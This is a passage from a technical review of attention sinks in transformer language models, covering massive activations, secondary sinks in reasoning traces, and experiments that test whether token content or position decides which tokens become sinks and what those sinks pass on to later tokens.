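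A token that attends only to itself has $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1$, so its output has length 1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.3$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has an output with squared length 0.37, or length about 0.61. The output is shorter because averaging cancels the parts in which the values differ. Measured lengths in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B follow the same trend, with an average of 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token at index 64.

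A token in the middle could also get an unmixed output if it attended almost entirely to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that full stops and line breaks do this. The initial vectors of these tokens are nearly parallel to the learned constants in the normalisation step, so the vectors are unusually long after normalisation. Early heads then make each of these tokens attend mostly to itself, whatever came before it.

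In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, to test whether this was enough to make it a sink. The share of heads in which it was a sink rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B. Massive activations also appeared. In Mistral-7B, the share rose only from 4% to 15%. Peng and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who could turn a middle token into a sink by blocking its attention to earlier tokens, but not by merely increasing the norm of its hidden state.

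These experiments show that a middle token can become a sink the same way the first token does, but Kiya and colleagues leave open whether ordinary full stops do. If full stops attend to themselves whatever came before, every full stop should become a sink, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first one gets massive activations. Oh and colleagues also found that the first full stop in Mistral-7B loses its massive activations when a BOS token opens the text. Earlier tokens must therefore be able to prevent a full stop from becoming a sink, and the full stop's attention to itself can't be the whole explanation.

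In GPT-2, the first token becomes an attention sink in a way that tokens in the middle cannot. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's massive activations to the learned position vector added to the first token. The first layer's feed-forward block turns this vector into the huge values. No later token receives this vector, which fits the finding that only the starting token in GPT-2 has massive activations.

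### Sinks without massive activations

Within a layer, attention runs before the feed-forward block, so the huge values that block writes, called massive activations, can affect attention only from the next layer on. In line with this, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that, for the BOS token, the largest jump in massive activations came two layers before the largest jump in the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, but in the same layer in Llama.

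Sinks can also form without very large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the normalisation. In the standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had a sink. In another model, they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately, so a few huge entries could no longer shrink the rest. The largest activation fell to 153, yet 61.0% of heads had a sink, and the model predicted text about equally well. The first token was still the main sink, so this model must have learned another way to give that token a key that attracts attention.

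Within an existing model, a sink can also form before the sudden jump in activation size. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the first token in Qwen3 became a sink at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40. The jump came at layer 6 in both groups, so it can't explain the sinks that formed at layer 3. They also found that, in several models, the overall spread of the tokens' hidden states changed about two to three layers before the sink formed, although how well this predicted the sink varied between sets of prompts.

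Massive activations are therefore one common way for a token to become a sink and are not part of the definition of a sink. However, the evidence that sinks can form without them comes from the first token, and a middle token may have fewer other ways to become one.

### Secondary sinks

The LLaMA2-7B full stop becomes a sink at the same depth as the starting token and stays one for about as long. Secondary sinks form later, often halfway through the network, and may last only a few layers. Wong and colleagues looked for secondary sinks in reasoning traces, the reasoning that models write out. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (DeepSeek-14B) write traces for 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 500 from the MATH dataset, then fed the same traces to models from 11 families.

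In DeepSeek-14B, 75 tokens in the 30 AIME traces became secondary sinks, or 2.5 per trace, all at layer 22. The 500 MATH traces contained only 214, or about 0.43 per trace. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks made up about a fifth of the secondary sinks, and the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 made up nearly a third. Wong and colleagues describe secondary sinks as semantically uninformative, but a digit in a mathematical solution can be the result of a step.

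The feed-forward block again does the writing. Wong and colleagues compared the 75 tokens with the BOS token at each stage of layer 22. What went into the feed-forward block had little similarity to the BOS direction, and what came out was almost perfectly aligned with it. Three further tests examined how this happens:

- **Principal components.** These are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few of them covered most of the variation in the block's inputs for 250 sink tokens. When Wong and colleagues fed the leading directions into the block one at a time, it turned them all into the same sink direction. Several unrelated inputs can therefore lead to the same result. The test is somewhat artificial, because the block normally receives a mixture of directions, and its response to a mixture isn't the sum of its responses to the parts.
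- **Clustering.** They plotted the future sinks together with other uninformative tokens, layer by layer. The two groups overlapped in the early layers and formed separate clusters by layer 19. The model thus seems to have largely settled which tokens will become sinks three layers before they do. They used t-SNE, a method that draws similar vectors close together and can make groups look more distinct than they are.
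- **Token swapping.** They replaced a future sink's activations in an earlier layer with the average over ordinary tokens. This often prevented the sink, and later swaps did so more often. The earlier layers must therefore supply something that the block at layer 22 needs. Replacing the whole hidden state removes everything specific to the token, though, so a successful swap doesn't identify what that is.

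Secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B lasted between 2 and 22 layers. The longer the vector that the feed-forward block wrote, the longer the sink lasted and the more attention it drew relative to BOS. Normalisation may explain this. Later layers keep adding other material to the hidden state, which gradually turns it away from the sink direction. If the BOS state points almost exactly in that direction, a token's similarity to it stays above 0.95 until the other material is about a third as long as the sink vector. For a sink vector of length 300, the similarity would fall below 0.95 once the other material reached a length of about 100. For one of length 3,000, that would happen at about 1,000.

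Wong and colleagues call each combination of starting layer and lifetime a sink level, and count three levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. They also found that attention to BOS is weakest in the middle layers, where secondary sinks emerge. They suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the weaker attention to BOS, but so far the only evidence is that the two occur in the same layers.

### Why only some models have them

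The numbers of secondary sinks in the 30 AIME traces differ enormously between models:

| Model | Rotary base | Secondary sinks | Main starting layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 1,000,000 | 75 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,000,000 | 87 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 134 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,000,000 | 33,727 | 7 to 9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1,000,000 | 7 | 14, 17 and 19 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 10,000 | 68,709 | 12 to 14 |
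| Phi-4 | 250,000 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 0 | |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,000,000 | 0 | |

Rotary encodings rotate queries and keys further as the position increases, and a larger rotary base makes this rotation slower. Ruscio and colleagues proposed that slower rotation weakens the first token's advantage and lets sinks form elsewhere. The counts of secondary sinks fit this proposal poorly. CodeLlama has none despite a base of 1,000,000, while Qwen2-Math-7B has more than 68,000 with a base of only 10,000. Wong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

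They link the jump from 7 sinks in Qwen2-7B to 68,709 in Qwen2-Math-7B to training on large amounts of mathematics, and suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning. But the rotary base also changed between these models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Qwen2-Math-7B's training texts may also have been much shorter than the traces, in which case part of each trace would be unlike anything the model had processed in training.

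Further training on reasoning doesn't reliably increase the number of secondary sinks either. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-14B on reasoning traces to make its 14B model, and the count fell from 87 to 75. Its 7B model has 1,284, compared with 95,854 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek built it from. But in Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 104 before post-training to 134 after it.

The largest counts probably don't describe attention sinks in the usual sense. The count for Qwen2-Math-7B amounts to about 2,290 tokens per trace. If all of them were sinks in the same layer, a token that could attend to them all would give each less than 0.0005 of its attention on average. These tokens were counted because they passed a test of similarity to BOS, and most can't have received much attention individually.

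Nearly all the models with secondary sinks belong to the Qwen line, including the DeepSeek models that started from Qwen. DeepSeek's version of Llama-3.1-8B has none, even though it also went through reasoning training. This suggests that something in Qwen's design or original training matters more than reasoning training does. The exception is Phi-4, which Wong and colleagues leave out of their list of families with secondary sinks. Their table shows 30 sinks in Phi-4's AIME traces and 500 in its MATH traces, exactly one per trace, all starting at layer 4. This regularity suggests that the sink forms on one particular token that every trace contains, which would make these sinks different from the scattered ones in DeepSeek-14B.

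More recent work has focused on the first token, so it has done little to settle how secondary sinks form. Yang and Song, for instance, did not examine sinks at other positions. The evidence still comes mainly from Wong and colleagues, who did not test whether secondary sinks affect the text a model generates.

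## Whether content or position decides which tokens become sinks

A token in LLaMA2-7B becomes a sink when its input to one feed-forward block points in the trigger direction. The token's identity, the surrounding text and the token's position could each cause this. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the others fixed, and the results differ a lot between models.

### Two factors and their interaction

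The simplest design crosses two tokens with two places. Let $S(c,p)$ be the attention that token $c$ receives at place $p$. The tokens could be BOS and an ordinary word, and the places could be the start and the middle of a text. Comparing BOS with the word at the same place shows the effect of content. Comparing BOS at the start with BOS in the middle shows the effect of position. The interaction is the difference between the effect of content at the start and its effect in the middle:

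$$I = \big[S(\text{BOS},\text{start}) - S(\text{word},\text{start})\big] - \big[S(\text{BOS},\text{middle}) - S(\text{word},\text{middle})\big]$$

Real models show each of the following four patterns. To compare $I$ across them, suppose that a sink receives attention of 0.8 and any other token receives none. If BOS becomes a sink at any position and the word never does, content alone decides and $I$ is 0. If the first token becomes a sink whatever it is, position alone decides and $I$ is also 0. If only a BOS token at the start becomes a sink, $I$ is 0.8. If being BOS or coming first is enough to make a token a sink, $I$ is −0.8.

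Testing whether content or position decides which tokens become sinks requires measuring the attention each token receives. The line-break experiment by Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which showed that the model still predicted well but not where its attention went. The measure also has to be comparable across positions, which rules out the raw total of attention received.

A token's position, in the strict sense, is its index in the sequence. A full stop might be the 30th token, the first full stop in the text and the end of a question. Only the first of these facts is about position, and the other two are part of the token's content. Experiments rarely change one of these without the others. Moving the full stop ten tokens later changes its index but also gives it ten more tokens to attend to, one of which may be another full stop. The first token in a text raises a similar problem,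 because it has the lowest index and also has no earlier text to attend to.

### In GPT-2, the position vector decides

Position is easiest to isolate in GPT-2 because the model adds a separate learned vector for each position to the token's own initial vector, so researchers can change one without changing the other. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* reports such interventions on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using 300 excerpts of 40 tokens each from ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. The effect was measured as the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each excerpt to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

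| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
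| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the huge values | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 | 100% |

Removing the first token's identity barely changed the attention it received, but changing its position vector eliminated the sink. Tokens 21 to 40 originally gave the first token an average attention of 0.563, more than sixteen times the 0.034 expected if attention were uniform. Changing the position vector reduced that average to 0.017, half the uniform value.

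The query bias in the table is a learned constant $b_Q$ that GPT-2 adds to every query. When the model multiplies a query by the key of token $j$, one of the resulting terms is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

This term raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every later token, which produces a vertical stripe. For the first token, $\Delta_j$ is exceptionally large because the key matrix is most sensitive, in the direction of $b_Q$, to the entries that hold that token's huge values. The position signals of other tokens mostly produce keys that point away from $b_Q$.

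The researchers also exchanged the position signals of the first two tokens after the first feed-forward block. The first token kept only 6.2% of its attention when they exchanged the signals as transformed by that block, but 99.0% when they exchanged the raw position vectors at the same point. Later layers therefore respond to the transformed signal. Exchanging the first token's signal with that of any other token gave similar results, and the researchers report that the sink moves with the signal.

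So a token in the middle of a text can become this kind of sink only if a researcher transplants the signal. The circuit can't be universal because, according to the study, other models have sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward blocks or without any position encoding.

### What a model with rotary encodings can tell about position

Llama, Mistral and Qwen have no position vectors to transplant, and their rotary encodings depend only on the distance between tokens. The causal mask still provides some information about a token's index, because later tokens can attend to more tokens.

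Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position matters to attention scores in these models. For each head, they predicted the scores from the distance between the two tokens alone, then added both tokens' indices as predictors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the indices explained a further 29.6% of the variation in scores when the attending token was among the first five. This fell to 3.2% for the 13th to 25th tokens and to 0.3% for the last tokens of the 256-token texts. Removing the causal mask reduced the figure for the first five tokens to 11.4%.

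The absolute position signal is fairly strong near the start of a sequence and very weak later. It could help make the first token a sink, but it could hardly explain why token 1,120 in a long text becomes a sink and token 1,121 does not.

Even the first token doesn't seem to need its index to be a sink, as texts with repeated tokens show. Consider a text that begins "the the the the". In the first layer, all four tokens have the same value vector $v$, so the fourth token's attention output is

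$$a_{41}v + a_{42}v + a_{43}v + a_{44}v = v$$

because the weights sum to 1. The first token attends only to itself, so its output is also $v$. The feed-forward block then gives both tokens the same result, and the same argument applies in every later layer. Rotary encodings change the weights, but the weights don't matter when all the values are equal. The fourth "the" therefore has exactly the hidden state of a first token, including any massive activations.

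Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, gave several models texts made of one repeated token. GPT-2 kept its sink at the first token, as expected from a model that adds a different vector at each position. Llama2 lost its sink, as Gu and colleagues had also found. Bloom, which uses ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers attention scores as tokens get farther apart, lost its sink too. In both models, attention became even, apart from a decline with distance.

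OpenAI's gpt-oss kept its sink on repeated tokens, even though it uses rotary encodings. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned number that each head adds to the softmax. This is plausible given the equation above, because with the extra number, the weights on actual tokens no longer sum to 1. If the number equals every token's score, the first token's output is $\tfrac{1}{2}v$ and the fourth token's is $\tfrac{4}{5}v$, so the model can distinguish them.

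*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repetitions of "the" drew far more attention than the other tokens in the same text, about as much as the first token draws in ordinary sentences. This is probably compatible with the Llama2 result, because no copy can stand out in a text made up only of copies, but all of them can stand out from other words when the text contains some. A token at index 4 can then be a sink for the same reason as the first token. The proof of equal hidden states covers only copies at the very start, though, because copies further on can also attend to the different words before them.

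### Moving BOS and EOS into the middle

BOS normally occurs only at the start, so the effect of its identity is hard to distinguish from that of its position. Ruscio and colleagues separated the two by moving BOS to index 8 (the ninth token, since indices start at 0). Using 64 Wikipedia excerpts, they measured the highest average attention each position received from any head. At index 8, BOS received 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B, so it can still be a sink away from the start.

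In Llama, however, index 0 still received 0.59 when BOS was no longer there. This value and the 0.92 must come from different heads or layers, since they add up to more than 1 for nearly the same set of attending tokens. Some heads in this model evidently follow BOS, while at least one attends to the start of the text whether or not BOS is there.

Ruscio and colleagues also replaced BOS at index 0 with a random uncommon token and conclude that this suppresses the sink, but this result is less convincing. In Llama, attention to index 0 fell below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.59 that index 0 received when BOS was at index 8. In Mistral-7B, index 0 received 0.27 with BOS there, and they give only an upper limit of 0.40 for the random token, so those figures don't show a decrease.

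Ruscio and colleagues' strongest evidence for position comes from Qwen-2.5-3B, which doesn't add a BOS token. Its first token is whatever the text begins with, yet at least one head gave that token nearly all its attention. They describe index 0 as a fallback when no earlier token competes to be the sink. They didn't test whether a special marker in the middle of Qwen's texts would have drawn the sink away.

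Kim and colleagues tested more positions, using EOS, the token that marks the end of a text. They replaced one token with EOS, kept the rest of the text the same, and recorded how often the token at that position was the strongest sink, after correcting for the number of tokens able to attend to it. They tested a standard model and one with a gate, a component that multiplies the attention output by learned numbers between 0 and 1 and weakens sinks.

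| Token in question | Strongest sink, standard model | Strongest sink, gated model |
|---|---|---|
| First token, no EOS in the text | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| EOS at the start | 93.0% | 70.6% |
| EOS a quarter of the way through | 87.8% | 75.3% |
| EOS halfway through | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| EOS three quarters of the way through | 95.3% | 99.0% |

In the standard model, position made little difference for EOS but much more for ordinary tokens. Kim and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary token halfway through was the strongest sink, but it can't have been more than 41.7% of the time, because the first token was the strongest sink 58.3% of the time. EOS therefore raised the share by 34.7 percentage points at the start and by at least 49.4 points in the middle. This negative interaction suggests that either being EOS or coming first can make a token a sink. Part of the interaction may be a ceiling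 effect, because a share that starts at 58.3% has less room to grow.

The gate reduced attention to EOS by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. EOS was still the strongest sink in most cases, so the gate changed the sink's strength far more than where it formed.

### A marker at a fixed place during training

Changing a trained model's input text shows which features the model responds to. Fu and colleagues studied how training selects those features. Following a design by Gu and colleagues, they trained models on texts in which a fixed mask token always appeared at the same index. When the mask token was at index 2, it drew the attention that usually goes to the first token. When it was at about index 16 or later, the first token was the sink.

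So the same token became a sink at one position but not at another, possibly because the tokens before the mask token can't attend to it and need another sink. This affects hardly any tokens when the mask token is at index 2, but a dozen or more when it is at index 16. Once the model has learned to use the first token as a sink for them, it can use that sink for every later token too. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

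They conclude that sinks do not depend on meaning, which fits the result, since the mask token is equally meaningless in both places. But the token's identity may still matter. In training, the mask token and its index always occurred together, so the model could have learned to respond to either one. Moving the mask token after training would show which one the model responds to.

The limit of about 16 tokens can't be general, because Kim and colleagues found that EOS could be the strongest sink three quarters of the way through a text. They also trained models on text with EOS tokens between documents, at irregular positions. When they excluded the first token and selected the strongest remaining sinks, EOS made up 58% of these in the standard model and 71% in the gated one. Perhaps a model learns to recognise a sink by its identity when the token appears in many places, and relies on the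 first token when a marker always comes late. Fu and colleagues used a fixed index and Kim and colleagues used irregular ones, which fits this idea, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

### Being the first full stop

Ordinary text has no BOS or EOS in the middle, so sinks there have to form on other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the middle sink is the first full stop or line break, so being the first token of its kind seems to matter. To test how a BOS before or after such a sink affects it, Oh and colleagues inserted BOS at different places in a short text that begins with the word "Summer".

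Without BOS, the first full stop was the sink in Mistral-7B and the only token with massive activations, even though "Summer" came first in the sequence. When BOS was added at the front, the full stop lost its massive activations, although it was still the first full stop and had moved by only one position. Being the first full stop is therefore not enough to give a token massive activations in Mistral-7B.

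When Oh and colleagues inserted BOS after the full stop, both tokens had massive activations. The full stop had to keep them because it can't attend to later tokens. BOS acquired them even though a sink already preceded it, so an earlier sink doesn't prevent BOS from becoming one, though it may prevent a full stop from doing so. In LLaMA2-7B, however, the first full stop kept its massive activations even with BOS at the front.

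In Mistral-7B, "Summer" did not become a sink even as the first token, which always attends only to itself. This also helps explain why Kiya and colleagues had so little success in that model when they forced token 16 to attend only to itself.

Software often adds BOS automatically, which can affect a search for sinks in the middle of a text. In Mistral-7B, whether the first full stop is a sink can depend on whether BOS was added.

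### Why most line breaks do not become secondary sinks

Secondary sinks are further evidence against the idea that position decides which tokens become sinks. Wong and colleagues found that they can occur anywhere in a reasoning trace. In Qwen3-14B, they are often line breaks or digits.

That doesn't show how likely a line break is to become a sink. DeepSeek-14B averaged 2.5 secondary sinks per trace from the AIME competition. A trace of 10,000 tokens with a line break every 40 tokens would have 250 line breaks. Even if every secondary sink were a line break, only 1% of the line breaks would be secondary sinks, so knowing that a token is a line break doesn't help much in predicting whether it will become a secondary sink.

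In a model with rotary encodings, every copy of the same line-break token enters the first layer as the same vector, so any later difference between two copies must come from the text before them. Only attention can introduce this difference, because it gives each copy information from different earlier tokens. Later feed-forward blocks can then increase it.

This fits the clusters that Wong and colleagues observed in DeepSeek-14B, since both attention and feed-forward blocks helped separate future sinks from other uninformative tokens. Most line breaks evidently reach layer 22 without the features that its feed-forward block needs to turn them into sinks.

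It is not known what in the preceding text produces those features. A sink might form after a completed calculation, for example, or after a change of approach. One could test this by changing the sentence before a line break while keeping the text the same length. If the sink disappeared, the original sentence would be responsible. If it survived, one could test the effect of position by restoring the sentence and adding unrelated text at the start, which would change only the line break's index.

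Many other mid-sequence sinks aren't punctuation either. Kim and colleagues excluded the first token in Qwen-1B and Pythia-410M and selected the strongest remaining columns, about 6.7 on average. Full stops, commas, line breaks and similar delimiters made up 43% to 45% of them, which is probably well above their share of ordinary text.

### How the answer differs between model families

Oh and colleagues repeated their BOS test in several model families. The table shows which tokens had massive activations.

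| Model | No BOS | BOS at the start | BOS in the middle or at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, Phi-3 | First token | BOS | First token |
| Llama-2-7B | First token, first full stop | BOS, first full stop | First token, first full stop |
| Llama-3-8B and 70B | First token | BOS | First token, BOS |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | First full stop | BOS | First full stop, BOS |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | None | BOS | BOS |
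| Gemma-2-27B | None | BOS | None |

In Llama-2-13B and Phi-3, position decides which tokens have massive activations. The first token has them whatever it is, and BOS doesn't when it comes later. In the two smaller Gemma-2 models, content decides, since BOS has them at any position and ordinary tokens never do. In Llama-3, both the first token and any BOS token have them. In Gemma-2-27B, only a BOS token in first position does.

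In Mistral and Mixtral, which tokens become sinks depends on content, specifically on whether the starting token is BOS and on the context of the full stop. Sun and colleagues listed the starting token among the sinks of Mistral-7B, but Oh and colleagues found massive activations at that position only when the token was BOS.

The table comes from a single short example and records massive activations, which don't always translate into the same amount of attention. In the smaller Gemma-2 models, tokens gave much of their attention to recent tokens even when BOS had massive activations. Phi-3 attended less to the first token than Llama-2-13B did. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention directly over 64 texts, and their results from moving BOS support the table for Llama-3 and Mistral. Their random-token result for Llama conflicts with the table, because an ordinary first token should have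 become a sink.

In GPT-2, as in some other models, position decides which tokens become sinks, although GPT-2 uses a position vector that the others don't have. In Qwen, the first token becomes a sink whatever it is, but secondary sinks depend on context and can form thousands of tokens later.

Even models of one family can differ: a BOS token in the middle of a sequence has massive activations in Gemma-2-9B but not in Gemma-2-27B. Such differences matter when a prompt joins several documents, each with its own BOS token. In Llama-3, every BOS token should become a sink, whereas in Llama-2-13B only the first should.

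## What a heavily attended token passes to later tokens

Models differ in which tokens become sinks, but every sink affects a head's output in two ways. It adds its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, $a_{ij}v_j$, and it leaves less attention for the other tokens.

### Adding a vector and taking weight away

Suppose a token can attend only to a sink and to one word with useful content:

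| Token | Weight | Value length | Length added | Length added once the sink is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Content word | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The word has a quarter of the sink's weight but adds five times as much. Removing the sink causes softmax to raise the word's weight to 1, which increases the word's contribution from 0.4 to 2.0. This increase of 1.6 is twenty times the sink's own contribution.

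The same split holds with any number of other tokens. For a sink at index $m$,

$$o_i = a_{im}v_m + (1-a_{im})\,\tilde o_i$$

where $\tilde o_i$ is what the head would output without the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats $v_m$ as zero, so that only the second term remains, and shows that its factor is a gate:

$$1-a_{im} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq m}e^{s_{ij}} - s_{im}\Big)$$

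Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising the sink's score $s_{im}$ reduces what every other token contributes to the head's output, and lowering it increases those contributions. In the example, raising the score by 2 reduces the gate from 0.2 to 0.033 and the word's contribution from 0.4 to 0.07. Lowering it by 2 instead increases the gate to 0.65 and the contribution to 1.3.

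With the gate at 0.033, the sink adds 0.097, more than the word does. Treating the sink's value as zero is no longer a good approximation, because even a short value vector can dominate the output of a head that attends to little else.

A contribution's length is only a rough guide to its influence, because contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel, and the matrix that combines the heads can amplify some directions more than others. Still, several studies find that sinks have unusual value vectors. Fu and colleagues report that the values of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens. A vector whose entries vary little is usually short, but it can be long if its entries are all equally large.

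Some sinks do pass on a lot to later tokens. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects false statements from the attention that sinks receive. It relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, even though its input contains only attention weights. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that Wu and Summa changed the images that image generators produced by editing the scores or values of sinks.

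### What the three accounts predict

Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what sinks do. They differ in what they imply about the sink's value vector and about a model that has another way to silence a head:

| Account | Value vector of a sink | If a head can output little without a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Resting place | Close to zero | Sinks should weaken or disappear |
| Constant bias | Not zero, and the same in every text | Sinks should remain, unless the constant comes from elsewhere |
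| Tag | Not zero, and different for different sinks in a text | Sinks that mark a group of tokens should remain |

One sink could fit different accounts in different heads, because each head has its own value matrix.

### A resting place for idle heads

A head that attends from verbs to their subjects has no relevant token to attend to when the current token is a comma. Softmax still makes it distribute all its attention, but it can keep its output small by attending to a token with a tiny value vector. Earlier work by Barbero and colleagues calls this an approximate no-op, because the layer leaves the hidden state nearly unchanged. Attention averages information across tokens, so many layers of it could make their hidden states too similar. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* summarises Barbero and colleagues' argument that approximate no-ops slow this mixing.

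The resting-place account works well for the first token, but it doesn't explain why a text needs more than one sink. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) raises this objection. Every later token can already attend to the first token, so a second resting place seems unnecessary.

Some sinks in the middle of a sequence may be substitutes for the BOS token. The first full stop in Mistral-7B is a sink only when the text doesn't begin with BOS, so it may replace the missing token. Secondary sinks could also be substitutes, since they form in layers where attention to BOS is weak. LLaMA2-7B is harder to explain, because its first full stop is a sink even when the text begins with BOS.

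A second sink also reduces the attention left for other tokens. If the first sink has a weight of 0.8 and a second one gets the same score, the two together hold 8/9 of the attention. The other tokens' share falls from 0.2 to 0.11, which almost halves their contribution to the output. Unless the model learned scores that compensate, the head would mix in less from other tokens at positions after the first full stop than at positions before it.

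### A constant bias

Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that sinks supply a constant vector. Many neural network layers compute $Wx+b$, where the bias $b$ is the same for every input. LLaMA's attention layers have no such term, but a sink with a fixed value vector could serve as one.

To test this, they split the attention output into the part from sinks and the part from all other tokens. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks in LLaMA2-7B are "Summer" and the first full stop. Their combined part of the output was nearly identical for every token that received it, and other texts produced very similar vectors.

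The two sinks can be interchangeable because they have almost the same normalised state, from which a head computes almost the same value vector $v$. (Rotary encodings don't affect values.) If a token gives 0.5 of its attention to "Summer" and 0.3 to the full stop, the sum is

$$0.5v + 0.3v = 0.8v$$

which is what it would get by giving 0.8 to either one. The full stop then passes on nothing about the sentence that it ends, at least in these layers.

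Sun and colleagues also changed the massive activations directly, in the layer where they first appear:

| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

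Perplexity is for Wikipedia text, and accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

These results show that the model's predictions depend on the massive activations but not on their small variations between texts. They don't show that the predictions depend on the constant vector the sinks add, because without massive activations a sink loses its key as well as its value. Attention then shifts to other tokens, and their contributions grow. That alone could ruin the predictions, as in the example where the content word adds 2.0.

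Sun and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models in which every head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belonged to no token. These models had no massive activations, while a model with an added sink token at the front still did. All the models predicted text equally well. This result fits either account, because the extra pair provides both a constant vector and somewhere to put unneeded attention. Fixing $v'$ at zero would distinguish the two accounts.

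The constant-bias account fits the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B well, but it may not extend to secondary sinks. A unit vector at the 0.95 threshold for similarity to BOS still has a component of length 0.31 perpendicular to the BOS direction. If a head's value matrix shrinks the BOS direction to a tenth and leaves the rest unchanged, the BOS component contributes a length of 0.095 to the value vector, while the perpendicular component still contributes 0.31. Most of what such a sink passes on would then be specific to that token.

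### A tag for the tokens that attend to it

Zhang and colleagues propose that sinks in the middle of a text mark groups of tokens. A sink catches the attention of a run of later tokens, and each receives roughly the same vector $a_{im}v_m$, which acts as a tag. The layer adds this tag to their hidden states, and later layers can use it to find the tagged tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this process "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish.

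A sink in the middle of a sequence can reach only the tokens after it, so tokens before and after it can end up with different tags. A constant vector added to every token couldn't distinguish them. The tags differ only if the sink's value differs from that of the first token. This isn't the case for the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, where tokens on both sides receive nearly the same vector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two older accounts describe the first token and that theirs describes later sinks, but this full stop is a later sink that doesn't fit their account.

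The paper's main example comes from Phi-3 Medium, where one head in layer 3 had two sinks. When the head's outputs were reduced to their main directions of variation, tokens clustered by the sink they attended to. A similar grouping was still visible in the input to the feed-forward block of layer 17.

The second grouping shows only that the groups remain distinguishable, though the paper treats it as evidence that the model uses the tags. Tokens that attend to the second sink also come later in the text and may share a subject, and either could explain why they still group together in layer 17.

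*Attention Sinks*, the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, reports that the tags can reveal whether a statement is true. It also reports finding the mechanism in reasoning models, where the mechanism involves more heads and explains more of the variation in hidden states. If a tag depends on whether a statement is true, the sink passes on more than a constant. However, later layers may not read this information from the tag, even if a probe can.

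### How a separator can select the numbers to average

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small attention model can solve a task with such tags. The model receives a list of numbers with a separator token, SEP, somewhere in it, and must output the average of the numbers after SEP. For the input 4, 9, SEP, 2, 6, the correct answer is 4.

Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$. The first entry holds the number and the second is reserved for the tag. SEP starts as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. The table follows the input through the two layers for $s = 100$:

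| Token | Initial vector | After layer 1 | Weight from the last token in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) | 0 |
| SEP | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 0.5 |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) | 0.5 |

In layer 1, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their initial vectors. The last token, 6, scores 25 with 4, 55 with 9, 13 with 2 and 37 with itself. Its score with SEP is 100, so SEP receives practically all its attention. SEP also receives practically all the attention from 2. The causal mask prevents the numbers before SEP from attending to it.

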